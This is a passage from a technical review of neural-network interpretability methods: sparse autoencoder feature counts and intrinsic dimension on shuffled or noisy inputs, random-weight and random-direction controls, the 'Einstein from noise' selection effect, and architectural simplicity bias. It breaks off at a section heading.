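In other studies, unusual inputs made a network's internal activity less varied. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that activity in the last layer becomes more concentrated as tasks get harder. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) reports that random text lowers a peak in intrinsic dimension in the middle layers. But *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) reports that shuffling a single prompt raises the peak.

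These results concern different quantities, and even where the quantity has the same name, the researchers applied it to different sets of vectors.

| Quantity | Unit of analysis | Layers with the clearest effect | Change to the input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | SAE features active at each token | 9 to 11 of 12 | Shuffled words | More features |
| Top-k energy | Raw numbers in one vector per prompt | Last | Harder task | Fewer numbers dominate |
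| Intrinsic dimension across texts | Last-token vectors from 10,000 texts | Middle | Shuffled corpus | Lower |
| Intrinsic dimension within a text | All 1,024 token vectors from one text | Early to middle | Shuffled tokens | Higher |

### Concentration in the last layer

Jin and colleagues take the vector **h** for the final token of a prompt, at the model's last layer, and measure how much of its squared length lies in its largest entries:

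$$E_k(\mathbf{h}) = \frac{\sum_{i\in T_k} h_i^2}{\sum_i h_i^2},$$

where *T*ₖ is the *k*% of entries with the largest absolute values. If every entry had the same size, the top 10% would hold 10% of the total. If the entries were independent Gaussian draws, they would hold about 44%. Jin and colleagues call a vector sparser when this share is higher.

The experiments covered four kinds of difficulty, mostly in models from the Qwen2.5 family, which had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Concentration increased with the difficulty of mathematics problems, the number of wrong options in multiple-choice questions, and the length of the context. It also increased when a passage contradicted what the model had learned in training, with the share held by the top 5% of entries rising by about 6 percentage points. The trend appears in averages over many prompts but is noisy for individual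 ones. Prompt length may be partly responsible, since extra answer options and longer contexts both increase it.

None of these inputs was scrambled, so the main experiments don't show what shuffling does to the last layer. In the experiment on context length, the middle layers hardly changed and the effect appeared only at the end of the network, whereas shuffled text raised Pythia's L0 most at layers 9 to 11 of 12, just before the last layer. The two measures also differ in that L0 counts active SAE features, while top-10% energy is computed from the vector's raw entries. If an SAE feature points in a random direction, a vector made of that feature alone has an L0 of 1, but its top 10% of entries hold only about 44% of its squared length. A vector with a single non-zero entry has a top-10% energy of 100%, yet an SAE might need dozens of features to rebuild it. Concentration and L0 can therefore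 rise together.

The interpretations are harder to reconcile than the numbers. Jin and colleagues argue that training spreads familiar inputs over many dimensions and that unfamiliar inputs use fewer, whereas Suresh and colleagues argue that unfamiliar inputs use more concepts. Neither group measured both quantities on the same inputs, so the disagreement is unresolved.

The direct evidence that familiarity spreads activity out comes from small models that Jin and colleagues trained on artificial facts. In the largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, the top 5% of entries held 27.5% of the squared length at the start of training, nearly 32% after about 1,300 steps, and 27.8% after 5,000. Random Gaussian entries would give 28%, so the well-trained model's activity was about as spread out as theirs. After 2,500 steps, that share was 29.6% for memorised facts and 30.1% for unfamiliar combinations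 of rules. The difference was small, and the smaller models showed no clear trend.

### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which a set of points varies locally. Points along a curled wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even though the wire takes up three dimensions of space. One can estimate it from the distances between neighbouring points. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If points are spread evenly in *d* dimensions, the number within a distance *r* grows as *r*ᵈ. Given *r*₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside that radius, so

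$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > \mu\right) = \mu^{-d}.$$

The median ratio of the two distances is 2^(1/*d*), which gets closer to 1 as the dimension *d* increases. It is 2 for a line, about 1.07 in ten dimensions and about 1.02 in forty. Cheng's and Viswanathan's groups used GRIDE, a version of this method that can also use more distant neighbours.

Cheng and colleagues took samples of 10,000 texts, each 20 tokens long, and kept only the last token's vector from each text. In all five models they tested, the intrinsic dimension of these vectors rose to a peak, usually between layers 7 and 20 of 32. Shuffling the text greatly reduced the peak, and untrained models had none. In Pythia, the peak developed during training. They conclude that the peak reflects linguistic processing the model has learned.

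They shuffled the tokens across a whole corpus before cutting it into texts, so a single text could mix words from many documents. The result keeps the overall word frequencies but has no topic, which makes it closer to noise than the shuffled articles in Suresh and colleagues' experiments.

Viswanathan and colleagues instead analysed each of 2,244 texts separately, using all 1,024 of its tokens. With Llama 3 8B, the peak grew higher as they cut a text into smaller blocks and shuffled them. In another test, they kept the word order and replaced some of the words with random ones. Replacing 10% was enough to raise the dimension measurably, and the increase levelled off when they had replaced 40–60%.

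The opposite results are compatible because the points represent different things. When each point stands for a whole text, ordinary texts differ in subject, grammar and much else that the model can represent at the final token. Random word lists give it less to represent, so their points span fewer dimensions. When each point stands for one token of a single text, the tokens of an ordinary text share a context that limits how they vary. Shuffling weakens that context, and the tokens spread out. Viswanathan and colleagues ran both analyses on the same model and corpus and found that shuffling lowered the dimension across texts and raised it within a text, which confirmed that the unit of analysis makes the difference.

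Results still conflict on how dimension relates to surprisal, which measures how improbable the next word is under the model. Viswanathan and colleagues found a positive correlation of about 0.7 within single texts. They cite earlier correlations across texts of 0.51 and −0.46, the second not statistically significant. Those analyses used different methods and sets of models and texts, so it isn't clear whether the sign changes.

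The dimension also depends on whether the measure allows for curvature. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) generated 17-word sentences from a template with 12 slots and 50 possible words for each. For 10,000 last-token vectors, they measured the intrinsic dimension, which allows for curvature, and the linear dimension, which is the number of straight directions needed to capture 99% of the variation. Shuffling the words in each sentence lowered the intrinsic dimension but raised the linear one. The vectors lay near a surface with fewer dimensions, but that surface curved through more of the space.

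Lee and colleagues let all 12 slots vary independently in some sets of sentences and tied the words together in groups of four in others, leaving only three independent choices. For intact sentences, intrinsic dimension was about 25 higher when all 12 slots varied independently. Shuffling nearly erased this difference, but only in models past about step 1,000 of training, when their scores on language tests also began to improve. Linear dimension instead followed how hard the raw text was to compress with an ordinary file compressor, and in most models it did so from the start of training. The effect of shuffling on intrinsic dimension therefore looks learned, while the link between linear dimension and compressibility seems to depend a good deal on architecture.

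Linear dimension is the more relevant measure for L0, because an SAE rebuilds vectors by adding up straight directions. If shuffled text spreads vectors over more of those directions, an SAE may need more features even though the vectors have fewer independent ways of varying. Linear dimension and incompressibility had a correlation of 0.86 or more in most models, but the correlation was −0.50 in Pythia-160m, the model in which Suresh and colleagues found the doubling of L0.

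### Two readings of a higher count

Suresh and colleagues prefer the reading that a network represents more possible meanings when its input lacks structure. In a shuffled text, the word "bank" may have no nearby words that show whether it means a riverbank or a business, so features for both meanings could stay active. The network might also represent more candidates for the next word. If every way of dividing probability among *D* candidates is equally likely, the average uncertainty is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*D*, which grows roughly as the logarithm of *D*. Viswanathan and colleagues use this calculation to explain why a text with a higher intrinsic dimension also has less predictable words. L0 increases most in late layers, where the model is close to producing a prediction, which fits the idea that the extra features represent candidates for the next word.

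The alternative is that the dictionary fits familiar activations and needs more entries to rebuild unfamiliar ones. Consider two properties, with directions **a** and **b** at right angles and each of length 1, that nearly always occur together in ordinary text. An SAE can rebuild **a** + **b** using two features with a strength of 1 each, for a total activation of 2. Or it can learn one combined feature in the direction

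$$\mathbf{c} = \frac{\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}}{\sqrt{2}},$$

which rebuilds the same vector with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty on total activation favours the combined feature. Shuffling then separates the words that used to bring the two properties together, and **a** appears with some other property **e** for which the dictionary has no combined entry. The L0 goes from 1 to 2, but the network is still representing two properties, as it did before.

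Suresh and colleagues (2026) come close to this second reading. They treat the number of features as an estimate of how long a description the input needs, and say that the estimate doesn't require any one feature to be meaningful. Yet they also describe the extra features as "spurious concepts" that may distract the model. A long description can simply mean that the code suits the input badly, as when Morse code designed for English is used for Polish.

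Several results favour the dictionary explanation. In the small GPT-2, typos raised the SAE's reconstruction error as well as the number of active features, so the dictionary was fitting the activations less well. Passages from Shakespeare had the same two effects, and a score combining them rated the passages as even less familiar than stories with typos in half the words. Shakespeare isn't meaningless, so the count must respond to unfamiliarity in general. For the image model, the L0 is higher than the number of dimensions, which makes the first reading hard to defend.

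However, the SAE's dictionary can't explain every effect of shuffling text. Viswanathan and colleagues used no SAE and still found that the vectors within a text spread out when its order broke down, so the network's representations do change. But a wider spread between tokens doesn't show that any one token carries more interpretations, so this finding doesn't establish what the doubling of L0 means. The SAE at layer 9 of Pythia captures 81% of the variance on ordinary text. A large drop on shuffled text would suggest a poor fit, but Suresh and colleagues don't report that figure.

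A crossed experiment would separate the two readings. Researchers could train one SAE on a model's responses to ordinary text and another, with the same settings, on its responses to shuffled text. They would then run both SAEs on both kinds of text and record how many features each needs to reach the same reconstruction accuracy. If shuffled text leads the model to more interpretations, it should need more features than ordinary text even when each is run through the SAE trained on it. If the difference comes from the dictionary, each SAE should need fewer features for the kind of text it was trained on, and the two matched counts should be about equal. If both effects contribute, matching the SAE to the text would narrow the gap but not close it.

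Another check needs no new training. Researchers could measure how far shuffling moves the vectors at layer 9, move vectors from ordinary text just as far in random directions, and count the active features again. If the L0 doubled there too, the rise would need no explanation in terms of meaning. If it didn't, they could remove the extra features that shuffling activates and see how the model's predictions change. For example, removing a feature for the river sense of "bank" should make words such as "water" less likely to come next, while removing a random direction of the same size should not.

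Suresh and colleagues have already trained SAEs on static and on photographs for every layer of CLIP, which is most of what the crossed experiment requires for images. But they would need to retrain these SAEs with a much stronger sparsity penalty to bring the counts of active features well below 768.

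## Untrained networks and random directions as controls

An analysis that finds dogs in noise is evidence about what a network has learned only if it finds fewer dogs when the learned structure is removed. Researchers can test this by running the same analysis on a network with random weights, or by keeping the trained network and replacing the features with random directions. Suresh and colleagues did neither with CLIP. Other groups have done both, mostly with language models and older image classifiers, and found that much of the apparent meaning remained.

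### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions of it. The first was the model before any training. The second had random Gaussian weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The third was similar but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. Every model processed ordinary web text.

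A second language model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 100 features from each SAE. For each feature, it wrote a description of what the passages that activated the feature had in common. It then used the description to predict whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

For Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained and random models overlapped. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively poorly, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separate trained one-layer transformers from random ones. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and random models about equally well. Models with Gaussian weights as large as the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than the model before training did, so part of the resemblance may depend on the size of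 the weights.

The features themselves were different. In the untrained 6.9B model, one feature at layer 12 responded to the word "trainers", whether the passage was about tennis coaches, training equipment or running shoes. In a fully random version, a feature at layer 20 responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Llama described that feature as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, so an automatic description can name a theme when the feature responds only to a repeated string of letters.

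Heap and colleagues measured this dependence on single tokens with an entropy,

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

where *p*ₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token *t*. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models it stayed low. Random models also had worse descriptions for features that responded to a wide range of tokens, while the trained 6.9B model had some features that responded to many tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Those features are the best candidates for learned abstractions, and an average score hides them.

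Random networks can give readable features because a token has the same embedding wherever it appears. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few entries from some dictionary, **x** = **Dz**, where most of the numbers in **z** are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix **W** gives

$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\mathbf{z}.$$

A random network changes the dictionary, but the same few entries are active, so an SAE can still find them. Random networks may also create some sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network, its responses to Gaussian noise were almost as easy to describe with a few features as its responses to data built from sparse features. An SAE trained on a network's responses to noise might therefore find sparse features even if the network had never been trained.

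Random networks do much worse when the features have to match something that the input does not state directly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) reviews an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues on transformers that process lists of chess moves. The researchers checked SAE features against the positions on the board. The best SAEs on a trained transformer scored 0.48 for how well single features matched board properties, compared with 0.11 for a random transformer. When they used the features to rebuild the whole board, the scores were 0.85 and 0.01. Random layers can pass on a word's identity, but a network has to work out a chess position from the moves.

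Even in chess, some apparently learned knowledge came from the form of the input. A simple classifier using the activations of a randomly initialized transformer scored 0.89 at identifying castling rights, which are correlated with the move number. In the first layer of a trained model, SAE features seemed to recover the board with a score of 0.52, but the score fell to 0.01 when the researchers ignored pieces still on their starting squares.

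Colours and textures are present in a photograph's pixels much as words are in a text, so a CLIP network with random weights might yield features for mesh or grass. A feature that picked out elephants in any pose would be more surprising.

### Why features of noise can score near chance

Heap and colleagues also ran a control resembling the experiment with static. They kept the trained Pythia weights but replaced each token's embedding with Gaussian noise, drawn anew each time the token appeared. Features from SAEs trained on the resulting activations scored near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed these activations poorly, and the errors tended to grow from layer to layer.

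This need not conflict with the discovery of dog features in CLIP's response to static, because Suresh and colleagues named those features using photographs, which could supply the meaning. In the Pythia control, the network received noise while Llama read the original text. The text was unrelated to the noise, so no description of the text could predict when a feature would be active, even if the SAE had found a direction that represents economics whenever the network reads real text.

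The results would probably be reversed if the two tests were swapped. Some features of the SAE trained on Pythia's response to noise might well score above chance on ordinary text. If people saw only the images of static that most strongly activated CLIP's dog feature, they would have nothing to describe. The near-chance score therefore doesn't show that directions learned from noise are useless for sorting real inputs, and the dog photographs don't show that anything dog-like happened when the input was static.

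### Random directions in trained networks

The idea that any direction in a trained network might look meaningful predates the use of SAEs to interpret language models. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, questioned the habit of naming a unit, one of the numbers in a layer's output, after the images that activate it most. They compared single units with random directions **v**, finding the images **x** with the largest values of

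$$\langle \phi(\mathbf{x}), \mathbf{v}\rangle,$$

where *φ*(**x**) is the layer's output. In a network for handwritten digits, the top images for a random direction shared a particular loop or stroke, just as they did for a unit. Random directions in AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs, also gave groups that looked meaningful. Szegedy and colleagues judged this by eye and didn't count how often it happened.

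In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) took sentence vectors from the last layer of BERT, a language model, and asked annotators to look for patterns in the sentences whose vectors lay furthest along a given direction.

| What determined the set of sentences | Number tested | Sets with a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A single coordinate of the vector | 25 | 80% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% |
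| Random choice of sentences | 29 | 14% |

The samples are small. If each coordinate or direction contributed one set, the margin of error on the gap between 80% and 82% is about 20 percentage points, so coordinates could be somewhat better or worse than random directions. But random sentences did far worse than either, so the annotators' willingness to find patterns doesn't fully explain the results.

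The names also depended on which texts were used. One coordinate had a clear pattern in each of three collections, but the three patterns were incompatible. Across four collections, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the way BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to be alike. They also note that each collection covers only a narrow part of the language.

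Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) provide the main evidence on the other side in *Network Dissection*. They used images whose pixels people had labelled with 1,197 concepts, including objects, materials and colours. For each unit in a layer of AlexNet, they marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared these with the places labelled with each concept. The score was the area common to both divided by the area covered by either, and a unit counted as a detector if its best score was above 0.04.

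They then rotated the layer's 256-dimensional space at random. The rotation preserved all the information, so a network that undid it would give the same answers. But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. If most directions were equally meaningful, the rotation should have changed which concepts had detectors but not how many did.

These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the images with the highest activation. Bau and colleagues compared activations with labels across a whole collection, so a direction's score as a dog detector fell whenever it missed part of a dog or included a piece of carpet. The images that activate a random direction most strongly can therefore all show dogs even if the direction is a poor detector of dogs overall.

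Bau's result may not carry over directly to CLIP's residual stream. AlexNet applies its nonlinear step to each unit separately, which may cause training to align concepts with individual units. The residual stream has no such step between layers, so its individual coordinates may be no more special than other directions. The useful comparison for an SAE feature is with random directions, on a test that covers all the photographs rather than just the top few.

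### Why the top 16 photographs look alike

Suresh and colleagues used 50,000 photographs. If activations along a direction follow a bell curve, the 16 photographs with the highest activations lie at least 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. That far above the mean, a small difference in average activation between two groups of photographs has a large effect on which group appears in the top 16.

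Suppose that both dogs and other subjects follow bell curves with the same spread, but that the average for dogs is *δ* standard deviations higher. At a position *t* standard deviations above the average for other subjects, the odds that a photograph shows a dog are higher than the overall odds by a factor of

$$e^{\delta t-\delta^2/2}.$$

With *δ* = 1 and *t* = 3.8, the factor is about 27. The table shows how this factor affects the top 16 if 12% of all the photographs are of dogs.

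| Average lead of dogs, in standard deviations | Chance that a random dog ranks above a random other subject | Dogs expected in the top 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 7 |
| 1 | 76% | 13 |
| 1.5 | 86% | Nearly all |

A direction with a lead of 1 would be a poor dog detector, since it would rank a dog below another subject about a quarter of the time. But 13 of its top 16 would be dogs, so almost anyone would call it a dog feature, and it might well pass the purity test too.

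A random direction won't necessarily have a lead that large. If activations vary equally in *n* dimensions and the centres of the two groups are *D* standard deviations apart, the typical lead along a random direction is *D*/√*n*. If CLIP's activations varied equally in all 768 dimensions of its residual stream, the centres would have to be about 28 standard deviations apart for a typical lead of 1. If nearly all the variation lay in 20 dimensions, 4.5 standard deviations would be enough. The effect is therefore strongest in a network that groups images by content along a few dominant directions. It is easy to measure how often random directions in CLIP produce a clear theme, because each direction only requires ranking the same photographs again.

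### Einstein from noise

Structural biologists have had a similar problem with images from electron microscopes. To photograph a protein without destroying it, they have to use so few electrons that each image is mostly noise. They therefore average many thousands of images, often after aligning them to a template of the expected shape. *Einstein from Noise* (Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory, 2024) analyses what happens if the images contain no protein. In the standard demonstration, the template is a portrait of Einstein. A computer shifts each image of pure noise to the position where it best matches the portrait, and the average of the shifted images looks like Einstein.

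The portrait appears because the choice of shift depends on the noise. Let **x** be the template, scaled to length 1, and let **n** be an image of noise in which every pixel has a variance of 1. At any fixed shift, the match between them averages zero. But alignment always picks the best shift, so the average of the aligned images, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\langle\hat{\mathbf{x}},\mathbf{x}\rangle = \mathbb{E}\max_{\ell}\,\langle\mathbf{n},T_\ell\mathbf{x}\rangle > 0,$$

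where *T*_ℓ shifts the template by ℓ. For an image with 10,000 pixels and as many possible shifts, the best match would average about 3.9 if the shifts were independent. The leftover noise in an average of *M* images has a length of about √(10,000/*M*), so the template would begin to dominate after roughly 700 images. In practice it takes more, because neighbouring shifts of a real portrait give similar matches.

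Balanov and colleagues prove that, as the number of images grows, the Fourier phases of the average approach those of the template. Fourier phases determine where edges and outlines fall, so the average is recognisable even though its contrast at different scales can differ from the template's. This problem was central to a dispute over a 2013 structure of an HIV molecule, in which critics asked whether the images contained the molecule or only noise.

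Collecting more images makes the error look more convincing. Yin and Ling (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*, study a version in which the computer rotates sets of points to match a template. They show that the average of pure noise keeps the template's main directions but may be stretched or shrunk along them. More data reduces the random variation but not this bias. A faint real signal of strength *η* may change the average by only order *η*², so a stable result can still mostly reflect the template.

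Naming CLIP's features is closer to a variant that Wang and colleagues analysed and Balanov and colleagues also describe. The variant averages only the noise images that best match the template, instead of aligning all of them, and a picture again emerges. With CLIP, the researchers ranked real photographs by how well they matched a direction learned from static. The dogs in those photographs are really there, but the theme the photographs share may come from how they were selected rather than from the static.

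A microscopist can test whether a face came from the template by changing the template. If a portrait of someone else produces that person's face from the same noise, the face came from the template. The equivalent test for CLIP is to name each feature again using a different collection of photographs, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with texts. If a feature named "dog" is renamed "carpet" when the collection has no animals, it may respond to a texture that dogs and carpets share.

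### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Random directions can also replace parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with one of these parts frozen at its random starting values. In a milder version, the decoder's directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

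The milder version came close to ordinary SAEs. At layer 12 of Gemma, it scored 0.88 on an automatic test of descriptions, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. In one comparison it captured 79% of the variance in the activations, and the fully trained SAE captured 85%. It also matched or beat ordinary SAEs on a test of causal editing, in which researchers try to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

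However, these directions weren't really random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a similarity of 0.6 to something entirely different that it learned. Two random directions in a space with more than 2,000 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is far above chance, and a direction can learn a great deal while staying this close to its starting value.

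Freezing the decoder or encoder completely did more damage. With a frozen decoder, the SAE captured 58% of the variance and scored 0.57–0.62 on causal editing, compared with 0.72–0.74 for fully trained SAEs. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features had a description score above 0.7. But the frozen decoder matched full training, at 0.70, on a test of whether a single feature could identify a concept such as a text's topic or sentiment. With 73,728 random directions to choose from, some are likely to line up with any given concept.

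Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE captured 71% of the variance. But three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the features that produced the data.

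The evidence for SAEs comes from tests that the random versions fail. Shi and colleagues point to the chess results and to work by Makelov and colleagues, who edited a few features to try to control how GPT-2 works out which person a sentence refers to. These edits worked markedly worse with a frozen-decoder SAE than with a trained one. The gap in identifying concepts also widens when researchers use five features instead of one, which suggests that trained features work better in combination. The near-tie on causal editing is informative only at Gemma's layer 12, because both kinds of SAE scored close to 0.5 at the other sites tested. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

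The frozen SAEs all worked on the activations of a trained language model, so a readable feature could get its meaning from the model even if the SAE's training had little effect on the feature's direction. The same could be true of CLIP's dog feature in the experiment with static, and testing a random CLIP would not reveal it.

### Dead salmons and explicit alternatives

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and analysed the scan with the usual methods. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many points without correcting for their number. If a scan has 1,000 independent points and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 50 will seem to respond.

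*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks needs a similar correction, but that statistical chance is often the wrong comparison. A random network is not quite like a dead fish, since it carries a good deal of information about its input. The paper proposes running the full analysis on *B* random networks and calculating

$$p = \frac{1+\text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B+1}.$$

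A small *p* means a random network rarely does as well as the trained one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual 5% threshold.

Three experiments show how much the choice of comparison matters. In each, researchers trained simple classifiers or regressions to predict a property from a language model's activations, and compared the trained model with 100 random versions.

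| Property read from the activations | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Every layer is better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | Consistently better | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places (Pythia-160m) | Much better, even before the first layer | The final layers are clearly better |

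BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite the result for film reviews. Words such as "awful" reach the classifier through random layers too, and the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, though it didn't become significant. For places, the random versions kept the trained embeddings, which already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced that to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did better than the random ones, so here the test supports the claim that later layers learned something about geography.

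*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the improvements to interpretability methods proposed so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical corrections. This is its response to some researchers who would object that better methods will solve these problems without a new statistical framework. The paper exempts exploratory work meant only to suggest hypotheses, and the search for features in static could count as that. But the claim that CLIP ascribes concepts to static is a hypothesis about the network, so it needs a test it could fail.

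A result that is stronger in a trained network than in a random one can still have more than one explanation. Suppose a network copies its input to two places, A and B, and answers "yes" if either contains a 1. Removing A or B alone doesn't change any answer, although the network uses both. Similarly, if suppressing CLIP's dog feature had no effect on CLIP's response to static, another pathway could have compensated. A clear effect would be easier to interpret, as long as suppressing a random direction by the same amount had a smaller effect.

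Most of these checks would take little compute for CLIP. Training one SAE takes 35 minutes, so training one for the same layer of 20 random networks would take about 12 hours on a single graphics processor. Random directions need no training. The table lists the checks that would help most in finding out where the features found in static come from.

| Control | If the result is about the same | If the result is clearly different |
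|---|---|---|
| Measure the purity of photographs chosen at random | A high purity score is no evidence of a theme | The feature's top photographs share a theme, whatever its source |
| Replace the learned features with random directions in the trained CLIP | The way CLIP arranges photographs is enough to explain the themes | The SAE found directions that are better than arbitrary ones |
| Train SAEs on static using CLIP networks with random weights | Architecture, the photographs or the method can explain the features | CLIP's training contributes to them |
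| Train an SAE on Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as CLIP's response to static | Only the overall shape of the response matters | The response has finer structure that the SAE uses |
| Name the features using a different collection of photographs | The names hold beyond the first collection | The names depend on which photographs were available |
| Steer with random directions of the same size | Steerability doesn't distinguish the features | The features have a particular influence on CLIP's answers |
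| Suppress a feature while CLIP processes static, and compare with a random direction | There is no evidence that the feature affects the response, though another pathway may compensate | The feature plays a part in how CLIP responds to static |

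## Why a network falls back on what it learned

Even if such controls showed that training shapes CLIP's response to static, they would not explain why a network applies what it has learned to an input with no content. Research on inputs far from the training data points to architectural bias, the learned prior and the training objective. The objective usually requires an answer to every input, so the network cannot leave static unclassified.

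### What untrained networks favour

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, studied networks with random weights that sort strings of *n* bits into two classes. The networks use ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For very wide networks and long strings, the nearest string in the other class differs, on average, in at least

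$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi\ln n}}$$

bits. That is about five bits for a string of 1,000. Flipping bits at random takes much longer to change the class: about *n*/3 flips in their simulations, or 330 for the same string. If a coin toss had decided the class of every string, the two numbers would be one and two. A network with random weights is therefore nothing like a random function, because it nearly always gives similar inputs the same answer.

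The proof depends on how strongly a network's outputs for two inputs are correlated. If the inputs have the same length and a cosine similarity of *t*, the outputs of a wide random ReLU network have a correlation of at least *t*. Two images of static with an average brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1/6, as in the CLIP experiment, have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so a random two-class network would put them in the same class at least 85% of the time. Image networks usually subtract an average pixel value first, which lowers the similarity considerably, but the example shows how a network can have a default answer to static before it has learned anything.

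In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) traced the preference for simple functions to particular components. They gave small networks random weights, plotted each network's output over a grid of inputs, and measured how much fine detail the plot contained. ReLU networks produced smooth plots at every depth and weight size. With other activation functions, such as tanh or sine, the detail increased sharply with depth and weight size. Residual connections and layer normalisation, both standard in transformers, favoured simplicity, but multiplying activations together, as attention does, had the opposite effect.

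Teney and colleagues found a similar bias in GPT-2 before training. They drew new random weights 1,000 times, started each network with one random token and let it generate 100 more. The sequences were easier to compress than random ones, and they became more complex when tanh or sine replaced the usual activation function. The researchers also built a network with no preference for simple functions. Plots of its output looked like white noise, and although it could be trained, it was practically useless. Some such bias therefore seems necessary for a network to generalize beyond its training examples.

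In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) measured sensitivity, the chance that flipping one random bit of the input changes the output. Sensitivity averages 1/2 for functions chosen at random. Transformers with large random weights mostly had very low sensitivity, much lower than that of LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences. With the usual initial weights, both types of network had low sensitivity, and transformers had somewhat lower sensitivity than LSTMs.

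Bhattamishra and colleagues describe the random network as a prior over functions. Let *P*(*f*) be the probability that random weights produce the function *f*. Among functions that fit a training set *S* perfectly,

$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

and every other function has probability zero. The training data rule functions out, and the architecture determines the relative probabilities of those that remain. This describes a learner that keeps drawing random weights until a network fits. Ordinary training works differently, but Bhattamishra and colleagues cite evidence that it arrives at functions with roughly the same probabilities.

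This kind of architectural bias is about how smoothly a network's output varies with its input. It makes a trained network likely to respond to static as it learned to respond to the inputs most like static. But nothing in random weights refers to dogs, even though sparse autoencoders can find features with good interpretability scores in random networks.

### What normalisation does to a weak response

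One might expect static to produce only a faint response, which later layers would ignore. Layer normalisation makes this less likely. It takes a vector **x**, subtracts the mean of its entries and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{x})=\frac{\mathbf{x}-\bar{x}}{\mathrm{std}(\mathbf{x})}.$$

Layer normalisation, which usually includes a learned scale and offset, gives the same result when its input vector is multiplied by any positive number, so (1, 2, 6) and (0.01, 0.02, 0.06) give the same output. If static produced a vector a hundred times shorter than usual, the next layer would still receive it at the usual size. CLIP and GPT-2 normalise the residual-stream vector before passing it to each layer, so the length of the vector a layer receives doesn't indicate whether the network's input contained anything recognisable.

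Normalisation enlarges every part of the vector equally, including parts that are the same for every image, such as the code for a patch's position, so the part specific to one image of static may still be a small share of the total. Normalisation also doesn't change the vector's direction, so a layer will still respond weakly if its weights are nearly insensitive to that direction. For example, if a layer responds to only 20 of 768 dimensions, a vector pointing in a random direction would have about 16% of its length in those 20. The layer would then add little to the residual stream, even though it received a vector of normal size.

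Layer normalisation also limits how extreme a network's output can become. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) analysed infinitely wide, fully trained networks. They prove that one layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the output, averaged over starting weights, within a fixed limit for every possible input. Without it, some training sets make the output grow without limit as inputs get further from the training data. In small networks trained on points from simple curves, the version without normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the versions with it levelled off. However, the guaranteed limit rises with the number of training examples, so an output within it can still be very confident.

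### The best answer when the input says nothing

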